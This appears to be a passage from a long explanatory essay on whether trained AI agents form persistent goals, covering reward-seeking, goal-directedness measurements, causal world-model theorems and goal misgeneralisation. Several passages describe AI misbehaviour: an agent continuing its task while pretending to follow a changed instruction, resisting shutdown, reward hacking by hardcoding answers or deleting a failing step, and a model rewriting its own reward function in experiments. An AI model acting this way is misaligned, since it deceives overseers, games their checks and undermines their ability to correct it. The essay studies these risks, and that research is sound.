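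The two sides could agree on nearly everything an agent does during a single task and still disagree about what it would do if its instructions changed. Suppose the software agent has spent an hour on the failing program when the engineer tells it to drop the repair and write documentation. Christiano's prompted model would start on the documentation, but an agent of the kind Soares fears would carry on with the repair, perhaps while pretending to write. Both may have behaved identically until then, including when they searched the disk for the missing library.

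One commenter tried to restate the dispute as a forecast. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that competed with a random novel from an American bookstore in blind comparisons by readers. If so, he was 85 per cent confident that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. He expected the apparent agency to come mostly from *scaffolding*, the program around a model that prompts it to plan, criticise its work and try again. Others objected that he hadn't said how to measure whether an AI is tool-like, and that almost the whole disagreement was about that question.

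### What the agent would want

Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things. He thought a system that earned high reward in many different situations was especially likely to want reward itself, or something reliably correlated with reward in training. Alex Turner had argued against the idea that systems would want reward itself in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

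Turner's reason is how the update works. GRPO, for example, uses the reward to calculate which attempts to strengthen, but the resulting policy doesn't need to observe, predict or care about the reward. If developers reward a robot for putting away trash, training strengthens whatever in its network leads it to recognise trash, go toward it and put it away. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and a robot with those grooves might have no interest in its score.

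Turner's view fits Soares's claim that the target may differ from what the developers rewarded. It fits less well with the second premise, because habits formed in training need not add up to a single target. An agent could have one habit for timeouts and another for failed tests, without an overall goal that keeps it on course.

The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This is easiest to see in agents that learn to predict reward and then search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. GRPO contains no such search, but a network trained with it could still learn to do something similar.

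Turner distinguishes two kinds of "reward hacking" in reply to the frequent claim that language models that cheat on their tasks prove him wrong. In the first, a model finds an unintended way to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers into its code. In the second, a model pursues reward for its own sake, and would reliably choose the reward over finishing the task if it could have only one. According to Turner, nearly all observed cases are of the first kind. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic led a version of its model Claude by gradual steps toward rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1 per cent of some 33,000 trials.

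A low rate of tampering is weaker evidence against reward-seeking than it looks, because a model could pursue reward without altering the function that computes it. Turner acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to test reliably why a model chose an action, and that a model that writes about getting "higher reward" may only mean doing well. He also thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining gives a language model the concept of reward, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen.

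### Whether shutdown is one more obstacle

Even an agent that wants something may not want it strongly enough, or for long enough, to resist being switched off. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, gave one reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, speaking only for himself. He agreed that developers could easily train an AI to deceive them by accident. But he said nobody is going to run reinforcement learning on attempts that last a year, and perhaps the limit will be "a week or a month at most". (According to the host Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview, developers currently go up to a week.) By default, Shah expects such an agent to learn to grab a high score by the end of the training episode. A plan to take power from humans makes sense only for an agent with a far more ambitious and distant aim.

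Shah concedes that aims learned on short tasks might extend to long ones, and that no argument rules this out. Training episodes may also get longer. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that its long-running models may act on their own for days or weeks. That statement describes the models in use, not their training episodes, but a company that sells models for week-long tasks has an obvious reason to train them on such tasks.

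A short-term goal also gives only partial protection. An agent that cares about its score on Friday has a reason to avoid being switched off on Tuesday, but much less reason to acquire money or influence that would be useful years later. Shah's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that agents would make long-term plans to take power than against Soares's narrower claim about shutdown.

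Other objections concern whether an agent that wants something will try to keep wanting it. One commenter compared many of her own desires to an apple pie business that forms when pies are profitable and dissolves without a struggle when they aren't. If an agent's wants were like this, a new instruction could end them. Someone answered that the baker's real aim is money or status, and that this aim lasts while pies are only a means to it. She replied that even the things people seem to value for their own sake change with experience, like a Go player's sense of an elegant move.

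A later reviewer of Soares's essay pointed out that an AI could want to finish a long task and also want to act honestly and helpfully. If the second want is strong enough, it prevails wherever the two conflict. People often act this way. An engineer may badly want to finish a repair tonight but still go home when the security team tells her to leave the server alone. The reviewer saw this as one possible solution but did not claim that current training reliably produces agents like this.

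### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

These arguments would be easier to judge if researchers could measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues calculate how fully a model uses its abilities from its average score on a task, the average for random actions, and the average it could reach at full use:

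goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

In one of their tasks, the model has to choose two blocks from a set and build the tallest possible tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height. The model can measure a block as often as it likes. To estimate how well each model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers first asked it only to report a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

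With four blocks, two chosen at random reach 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model could reach 16.8 according to the simulation, but actually reaches 16.2. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. Encouragement in the prompt helped Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but even then it performed well below its ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

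Two of the tests involved setbacks. In the first, the model had to plan two towers of nearly equal height and then build them. Random actions replaced a fifth of its own, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given design, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the design. In the second test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed once it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild.

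The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a lasting trait. But the score doesn't test whether wanting grows with success at long tasks, because its formula deliberately removes differences in ability. Soares defines wanting by outcomes, so a weak model with a perfect score would hardly want anything in his sense. The researchers also left out runs that a model failed to finish within about 100 steps. These were mainly runs by smaller models, but a test of persistence should count losing track of the task as a failure.

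In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues looked inside the network as well as at its behaviour. Their agent, a fairly small OpenAI model called GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of attempts, but picked up the useless key in 17 per cent. Of the moves that took it off the shortest route, 75 per cent were toward the key.

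Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because keys lead to progress in so many of the games in its training data. If so, this is a small example of the correlated aims that Soares describes, though the key delayed the agent much more often than it stopped the agent from reaching the goal. Experiments built to produce unintended goals test Soares's claim more directly.

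To find out why the agent made wrong moves, the researchers trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The agent may often have been pursuing the goal with a faulty map, in which case those mistakes don't show that it had stopped.

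Some of that figure could be coincidence, because with only four possible moves, a blurred map will sometimes favour the wrong one by chance. Over all moves, 82.5 per cent were optimal on the reconstructed grid, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grid, so the reconstruction was a poorer guide to the agent's behaviour. The reconstruction did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal. When they altered the network's internal activity directly, the agent's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they couldn't establish that the agent was using the reconstructed map to choose its moves.

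## What an agent must know to find another route

Many reinforcement-learning agents store a number for each action, its *value*, which estimates how much reward will follow. An agent can instead store a world model and use its predictions to work out a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The choice makes little difference until something blocks the agent's usual route. A stored value is quick to look up, but it doesn't record why the action was good, so the agent can't tell which of its values a new obstacle has made wrong.

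### A blocked route

Suppose an agent at a junction can go forward and reach the goal in three moves, or take a detour of six. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and a *discount factor* of 0.9 takes a tenth off the reward's worth for each move of delay. Going forward is therefore worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the detour 0.9⁵ = 0.59, since the last move earns the reward without further delay. The agent learned these values by *Q-learning*, a standard method that adjusts the value Q of action a in state s after every move:

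Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the state the agent has reached. The learning rate α, set to 0.1, is the fraction of the way the old value moves toward the new estimate.

Now suppose a wall blocks the usual route, so that moving forward leaves the agent at the junction. It gets no reward, and the best value at the junction is still the 0.81 for going forward. The new estimate is therefore 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and the stored value moves a tenth of the way there, to 0.802. Each failed push multiplies the value by 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.99. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, keeps pushing until 0.81 × 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.59, which takes 32 pushes.

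The agent is slow to turn because it judges its prospects after each push by the same estimate that the wall has made wrong, so it learns only that it has lost one move. Each extra move in the detour adds about ten more pushes. With a learning rate of 0.5, the agent would turn after seven pushes, but its estimates would then fluctuate whenever outcomes varied by chance. Occasional random moves are of limited help. If one takes the agent a step along the detour, it will at first turn back, because it values going on at 0.656 and still values returning to the junction at 0.729.

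An agent with a world model records after the first push that going forward from the junction leads back to the junction. When it recalculates, going forward is worth only 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53, because it wastes a move before the detour. The agent turns after one push. (An agent whose policy takes its earlier observations into account might also turn quickly, if training has taught it to use that memory.)

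Turning after one failure isn't always right, though. Suppose the obstacle is a door that sticks, and each push opens it with probability p. The value V of continuing to push then satisfies

V = 0.9 [0.9p + (1 − p)V]

and it exceeds 0.59 whenever p is above about 0.21. A planner that treats one failure as permanent would give up on such a door too early. To choose well it has to know how the door behaves, just as the software agent has to know something about the package server before it can decide whether another attempt is worthwhile.

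### Outdated models

The planner turned so quickly partly because its model already included the detour. In Dyna, a design Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, the agent learns its world model while acting and uses the model to improve its behaviour. In the version called Dyna-Q, the agent updates its stored values after every real move, records the result in its model, and then practises on remembered moves drawn from the model. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto describe how such agents performed in two mazes that changed partway through.

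In the blocking maze, the agents had 1,000 steps to learn a short route around one end of a barrier. The experimenters then closed that route and opened a longer one at the other end. Bumping into the barrier corrected the agents' models at the old opening, but the models still had a wall at the new one. The agents wandered behind the barrier for a while, earning nothing, and eventually found the new opening.

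Another version, Dyna-Q+, is designed for this situation. When it practises on its model, it adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward for a move, where τ is the number of steps since it last tried that move and κ is a small constant. A move therefore becomes more attractive the longer it goes untried. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university exercise sheet, has students explain why Dyna-Q+ did better in the experiment even before the barrier changed. Its extra exploration probably also led it to the short route sooner.

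In the shortcut maze, the agents had 3,000 steps to learn a long route before a shorter one opened. Plain Dyna-Q never switched. The old route still worked, so the agent had no reason to revise its model, and more planning only confirmed its choice. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut because the bonus sent it back to places it had stopped visiting.

Setbacks correct an agent's model of its environment only in the places it visits. A Dyna-Q+ agent compensates by regularly retesting walls that probably haven't moved. This takes a few extra steps in a maze, but on a company's computers the same habit would mean repeatedly trying actions that had failed or that someone had forbidden.

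### Causal models and changed environments

In a small maze, a table of moves is enough for an agent to find another route. Language-model agents have no such table, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) classes language models as implicit world models. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, for a large class of problems, an agent needs a model of its environment to cope with enough changes to it, however good the agent's learned habits are.

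The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*. People often take the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. As Richens and Everitt point out, it establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, so a regulator that did the same thing in every state would qualify.

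Their own theorems concern *causal* models. Such a model has a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. An *intervention* changes one of these distributions from outside and leaves the others as they were. For example, a package server that is down causes a timeout in the agent's terminal. If the agent sees a timeout, the server is more likely to be down. But if someone causes the timeout by unplugging the agent's network cable, the server is no more likely to be down than before. In symbols, P(down | timeout) is greater than P(down), while P(down | do(timeout)) equals P(down).

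Richens and Everitt mostly use *local* interventions, which change a variable's value according to a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. Examples include fixing a variable at one value and moving every object in a scene a metre to the left. A *mixture* applies one of several such interventions at random with given probabilities. An agent's *regret* δ is the difference between its expected reward and that of the best policy in the same situation.

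Suppose an agent's regret never exceeds δ under any mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of the type they consider, the agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the reward. The maximum error in each of the model's probabilities is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. With larger regret, weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that one can use a causal model with small errors to calculate policies with proportionally small regret.

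An agent's choices can reveal causes. Ceriscioli and Mohan give a numerical example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. An agent has to guess whether a variable A is 0 or 1, and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. When another variable B is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7, but an observer studying the agent doesn't know this probability. The observer sets B to 0 with probability q, otherwise forces A to be 1, and tells the agent what q is. A guess of 0 is then right with probability 0.7q, and a guess of 1 with probability 1 − 0.7q. A perfect agent switches from guessing 1 to guessing 0 as q passes 5/7, and the observer can calculate from this switching point that the unknown probability is 1 / (2 × 5/7) = 0.7.

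The same procedure with B set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1 that A is 0. Since the two probabilities differ, B must influence A. The observer can then move on to the causes of B. The intuition, according to *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, is that an agent that protects an outcome against every disturbance must account for the outcome's direct causes, then their causes, and so on.

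The most serious limit of the 2024 theorems is that they exclude tasks in which the agent's action changes the environment and thereby affects the reward. They cover a doctor who sorts patients by risk or a program that labels images, but not an agent that walks through a maze or installs a library. Nearly every task that has a detour is among the excluded tasks. Richens and Everitt expected that someone could remove the restriction, since they had made it mainly to simplify the proofs.

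Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version without it. But the proof in their earlier workshop paper assumes that the agent acts perfectly after every change and that an observer already knows the direct effects of the agent's action, so it doesn't show that a robust agent must have learned what its own actions do, the knowledge it most needs to find a detour. In another early version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), they wrote that they were still extending the result from perfect policies to policies with low regret.

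The theorems also assume that someone tells the agent what has changed. This strengthens the claim that robust agents need a causal model, because an agent that can cope without being told could also cope if told, so it needs the model too. But it weakens the claim that a causal model is enough. With a good model, the software agent could calculate the right response to a security shutdown if it knew there had been one, but it sees only a timeout.

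Not every obstacle is an intervention in the required sense, either. Richens and Everitt mention changes to the set of variables as an exception. If the obstacle adds something that wasn't part of the environment before, such as a new approval system in front of the server, a perfect causal model of the old environment doesn't determine what the agent should do. Unforeseen obstacles of a new kind may often add something in this way.

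### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do allow the agent's actions to change its surroundings. They ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in a single environment. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that an agent could act intelligently by responding to what it senses, without an internal model, because "the world is its own best model". Richens and colleagues argue that an agent that is general enough needs an internal model.

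Their environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes in full. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. Each subgoal specifies whether the agent must meet it now, at the next step or eventually. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

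They assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Here δ is a failure rate relative to the best policy. Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.25 of the truth for goals of depth 10, which isn't much use. The error shrinks to within about 0.07 at depth 100 and about 0.02 at depth 1,000. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must contain an estimate within 0.07 if it maintains that rate at depth 1,000. For rare transitions, the error can still be large relative to P, so an agent may know little about them. Unforeseen obstacles are probably often rare events.

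To see where the bound comes from, suppose a sticking door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An observer offers the agent two goals and asks it to signal its choice by its first action. Both goals require pushing the door ten times, but one requires it to open at most r times and the other more than r times. When r is 6, an agent that is good at choosing goals will choose "more than 6", which has a 65 per cent chance. When r is 7, it will choose "at most 7" instead. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range but also make the goal deeper, and ten pushes already require 21 subgoals.

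This argument doesn't apply to a short-sighted agent. If every goal must be met immediately after its first action, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It will choose the door over the window whether the door opens 90 per cent of the time and the window 60 per cent, or the door 50 per cent and the window 10 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer anything about the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for such goals.

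An experiment also tested whether the result holds when the theorem's assumption fails. Agents were trained on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The model extracted from each agent was still accurate on average, and its average error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agent could handle. That is encouraging, but the environment is tiny compared with a computer network.

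*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part and to policies that choose at random. For randomised policies, the theorem requires a relative failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite goals has at least half the success rate of the best policy, but its choice reveals nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't need to master every goal of a given depth, because choices between two sequences are enough.

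None of this would have helped the agent at the blocked junction. If it had stored values for enough different goals, those values would together have contained an accurate model of the routes. It could still have pushed 32 times, since Richens and colleagues prove only that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model would also describe the environment as it was before the wall went up, because the theorem assumes that the probabilities never change.

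Richens and colleagues conclude from the two sets of results that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in an old one. If two things always change together, an agent can plan well in the old environment without knowing which causes the other, but it needs that knowledge when something interferes with one of them.

### What training data can reveal

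Suppose the software agent trains on recordings in which an installer hangs in 10 per cent of sessions, and a certain lock file is on the disk in exactly those sessions. The file may make the installer hang, in which case deleting it would get around the problem. Or the installer may hang for some other reason and leave the file behind, in which case deleting it would do nothing. If nobody in the recordings ever deletes or creates the file by hand, both explanations fit the data equally well. Even a million more recordings of the same kind would not reduce this uncertainty, unlike the uncertainty that comes from seeing too few situations.

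Richens and Everitt conclude that, in general, an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data doesn't identify, however strong the incentive to learn it. Identifying the model usually takes interventions or extra assumptions about how the data arose. Data from a changed environment can also help. If a new version of the installer hangs less often and lock files also become rarer, that suggests the hanging causes the lock files.

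Reinforcement learning has an advantage here, since an agent that deletes the file and tries again is carrying out an intervention. But it learns only about the actions it tries, and it has little reason to try this one if another remedy already gets full reward. Recordings of a demonstrator also contain interventions, but she may have chosen them because of something the recording leaves out, as the engineer did when her colleague had told her about the maintenance. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that plain imitation can become systematically biased when the recorded observations are inaccurate and the environment then changes.

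Pretraining gives language models another source of information about the effects of actions. The training text includes reports of interventions the model never made, such as someone deleting a lock file and describing what happened next. Richens and Everitt note that these models score well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagree about whether they do so by reasoning causally.

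According to *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026), learned world models predict well, but their internal variables often mix several causes together, which limits their use when conditions change. Separating the causes could also make relearning faster. If a model stores how often the installer hangs separately from what a hang leads to, it has to update only one part when the frequency changes. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) shows that a causal model adapts much faster when the change affects the cause.

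### Whether this makes robustness hard

The theorems describe what a robust agent must have learned, but not how many training episodes that takes or whether current training methods can produce such an agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. This follows, since anyone who had such an agent could extract the model from it. But if learning the model were easy, this wouldn't show that the training is hard. Richens and colleagues give good reasons to think that learning the model is hard, including limited data, hidden common causes and the complexity of real systems, but they don't prove it.

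The lock file case is different because the data fits two causal models that call for different detours. No training method can then guarantee the right detour without further assumptions, however large the network. This obstacle to robustness comes from the data, and better data can remove it.

The theorems also set a high standard, because they concern agents that cope with every change in an enormous set. An engineer would be happy with an agent that gets past most outages, and that agent may not need to know much. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have less causal knowledge, but they leave it to future work to determine how much each set of changes requires. So the theorems cannot yet be used to estimate how much a software agent has to know about servers and security teams.

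When nobody can learn an accurate model beforehand, Richens and colleagues expect that the agent will have to learn some of it while acting, as fast as the environment allows. At the package server, the agent might read the administrators' notices or ask the engineer before looking for another copy of the library.

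## What a limited set of training situations leaves undetermined

The software agent will face new outages in use, however many it faced in training. Its training rewards may not determine how it should act in those cases, or which goal the rewards were meant to represent. More training of the same kind usually helps an agent act well in new situations, but it may do nothing to show the agent which goal its developers intended.

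### Acting in an unfamiliar environment

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of a fully observed environment. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. To study how agents handle new situations, researchers use a *contextual* version in which each state has two parts, s = (c, s′). The context c, such as the layout of a maze or the set-up of a company's network, stays the same throughout an episode, while s′ changes as the agent acts. The agent trains in a limited sample of contexts, but the goal is a high average reward over all of them.

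*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that generalizing to new contexts is hard even when they come from the same source as the training ones. Its example is a robot that has to find and feed the otters in a zoo. The robot can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so following the map earns more reward there. In new zoos it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5 per cent of the time, it would do better to look through the windows, but training has already taught it not to.

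The robot's problem is technically fully observed, because the map shows where the otters are. But a robot that can't reliably read new maps is in much the same position as one without a map. Ghosh and colleagues capture this idea in the *epistemic POMDP* (partially observed Markov decision process). After training, many possible environments still fit everything the agent has experienced, and some are more probable than others. In the epistemic POMDP, each episode takes place in one of these environments, drawn at random according to those probabilities, and the agent has to act without knowing which one it is in.

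They prove that an agent's expected reward in this imaginary problem equals its expected reward in new situations if the probabilities assumed before training were right. The best policy for new situations therefore allows for the agent's ignorance. It generally needs memory, because each failure is evidence about which environment the agent is in.

### A guessing game

To test this, Ghosh and colleagues turned picture labelling into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten labels is correct. A wrong guess costs 1 point, and the agent then guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with a neural-network version of Q-learning. On each new picture, it either guessed correctly on the first try or repeated the same wrong guess until the game ended.

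Suppose an agent believes that a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.5, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.2, and that these beliefs are accurate. If it keeps repeating its best guess, it succeeds in half of all cases and never finishes in the rest. With a limit of 20 guesses, it makes 10 wrong guesses per picture on average. An agent that eliminates each wrong guess and moves on to the next most likely label always finishes, and on average it needs

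0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7

guesses, of which only 0.7 are wrong.

An agent without memory can't rule out options it has already tried, so the best it can do is guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each option with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that option, which here gives 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. It then needs about 2.9 guesses on average. Randomness keeps the agent from getting stuck but wastes many guesses. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere doesn't solve the general problem either, because a good maze-solver should move decisively in mazes like those it knows and experiment only where it is unsure.

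In the experiment, both an agent that used elimination and one that guessed at random after its first mistake did better on new pictures than the trained agent. All three did equally well on the training pictures, so the training reward did not favor either flexible agent over the trained one. The argument that reward teaches flexibility holds only if the agent runs into setbacks during training. Once an agent has learned its training situations well enough to avoid every setback, it gets no more practice dealing with them.

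Language-model agents can have a related problem. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes two tasks in which an agent has to gather the information it needs. Reward rose during training, but the agents got no better at choosing informative actions, and sometimes got worse. They used what they learned poorly, so an informative action often earned no more reward than an uninformative one.

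When an agent lacks information, its best action can also be one that would be wrong if it knew more. Suppose the software agent can't tell whether an outage is accidental or deliberate, and thinks both equally likely. One of its two remedies gains 1 point if the outage is accidental and loses 2 if it is deliberate. The other gains 1 point if the outage is deliberate and loses 2 if it is accidental. Each remedy loses half a point on average, so an agent that can't find out more should do nothing, although doing nothing is never best once the cause is known. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such cases exist for agents without memory. They also show that a policy can be best in 99 per cent of the possible environments and still do worse than acting at random, if it loses enough in the remaining 1 per cent. An agent trained with rewards for the best action in each familiar situation will therefore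 tend to neglect cautious actions, such as waiting or asking the engineer.

### Training several policies to hedge

Nobody can list every environment that fits an agent's experience, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate the list with a small group of policies. Their method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels. The policies may learn different things where the samples leave uncertainty. A penalty keeps each policy from moving too far from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

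For example, suppose three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.8. The combined policy goes left with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53, whereas averaging the four would give 0.725. Taking the maximum makes an action that only a minority of the policies favor more likely than averaging does, and it worked better in the experiments.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of video games with program-generated levels, which lets researchers train an agent on some levels and test it on others. They chose four games in which earlier agents had done much worse on new levels than on the training levels. With 200 training levels, LEEP did better on new levels than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, in three games and about as well in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO did worse on new mazes the longer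 it trained, until it did worse than it had before any training. LEEP avoided this decline.

LEEP's policies have no memory, so it can't learn to eliminate failed options. Instead, it acts more randomly where its four policies disagree, which is a less efficient way to avoid getting stuck. All the levels came from the same generators, so the results only cover new variants of familiar obstacles. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* supports the general idea with a different method, in which several new networks learn to copy an already trained policy. It finds that the group can do significantly better than the original in new environments, especially when the copies learn from varied data.

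### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent may also act competently in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

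This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal in training. A badly chosen reward causes a different failure, as when the software agent passes a careless test by deleting the crashing step. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, and the agent did badly by that reward once the coin had moved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, and uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the developers supplied a poor stand-in for what they wanted.

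In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests. Opening each one used up a key, and only opening chests earned reward, so collecting keys did not coincide perfectly with earning reward, even in training. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, which made collecting every key a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

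One way to distinguish a misdirected agent from an incompetent one is to test whether its path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, this test gave a probability above 0.999 that an agent that walked to where the goal used to be was goal-directed, and a probability of 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and an assumed probability for each, and it quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

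Even in CoinRun, it isn't obvious what the agent's goal was. PPO trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward will follow. The estimating network gave high values to positions by the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, even though the estimates were highest just before the wall. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, which supports the suspicion that habits formed in training need not serve a single goal.

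An example from DeepMind (2022) is even closer to the problem of obstacles. An agent was supposed to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, but had learned to follow a companion instead. When the companion took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points. It could observe the losses but did not treat them as a reason to stop following, so its persistence made the result worse.

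### Why skill carries over when the goal does not

CoinRun levels differ in their gaps, platforms and enemies, so an agent that jumps badly loses reward in many of them. This is true whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, because it has to survive to reach either. Training therefore tests the agent's skill in many different ways, but it never tests which of the two goals the agent is pursuing, because reaching one always means reaching the other. Training on a thousand more levels of the same kind would improve the agent's jumping but still leave its goal undetermined.

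When two goals earn the same reward, the agent tends to learn whichever is easier. Langosco and colleagues expect the easier goal to be the one that depends on simpler features or offers more frequent signs of progress. Moving right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin, and keys turn up more often than opened chests. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that if two goals both fit the training environment but differ substantially elsewhere, many training methods may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new situations.

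It is hard to predict which features an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. When they tested the agents with pairs of objects that included unfamiliar colours and shapes, shape usually mattered more than colour.

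Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored every object using three quarters of the pairs, and in the remaining pairs the agent preferred the higher-scoring object about 90 per cent of the time. Training had never required the agents to rank the objects. Agents also remained attracted to features of their first target after training on a different target, and established preferences made new ones harder to form. If larger systems behave the same way, later training may not fully replace a goal learned early.

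If getting the program to run and doing what the people in charge want had always earned the software agent the same reward in training, the security shutdown could present it with a choice between the two.

### Finding the levels that separate two goals

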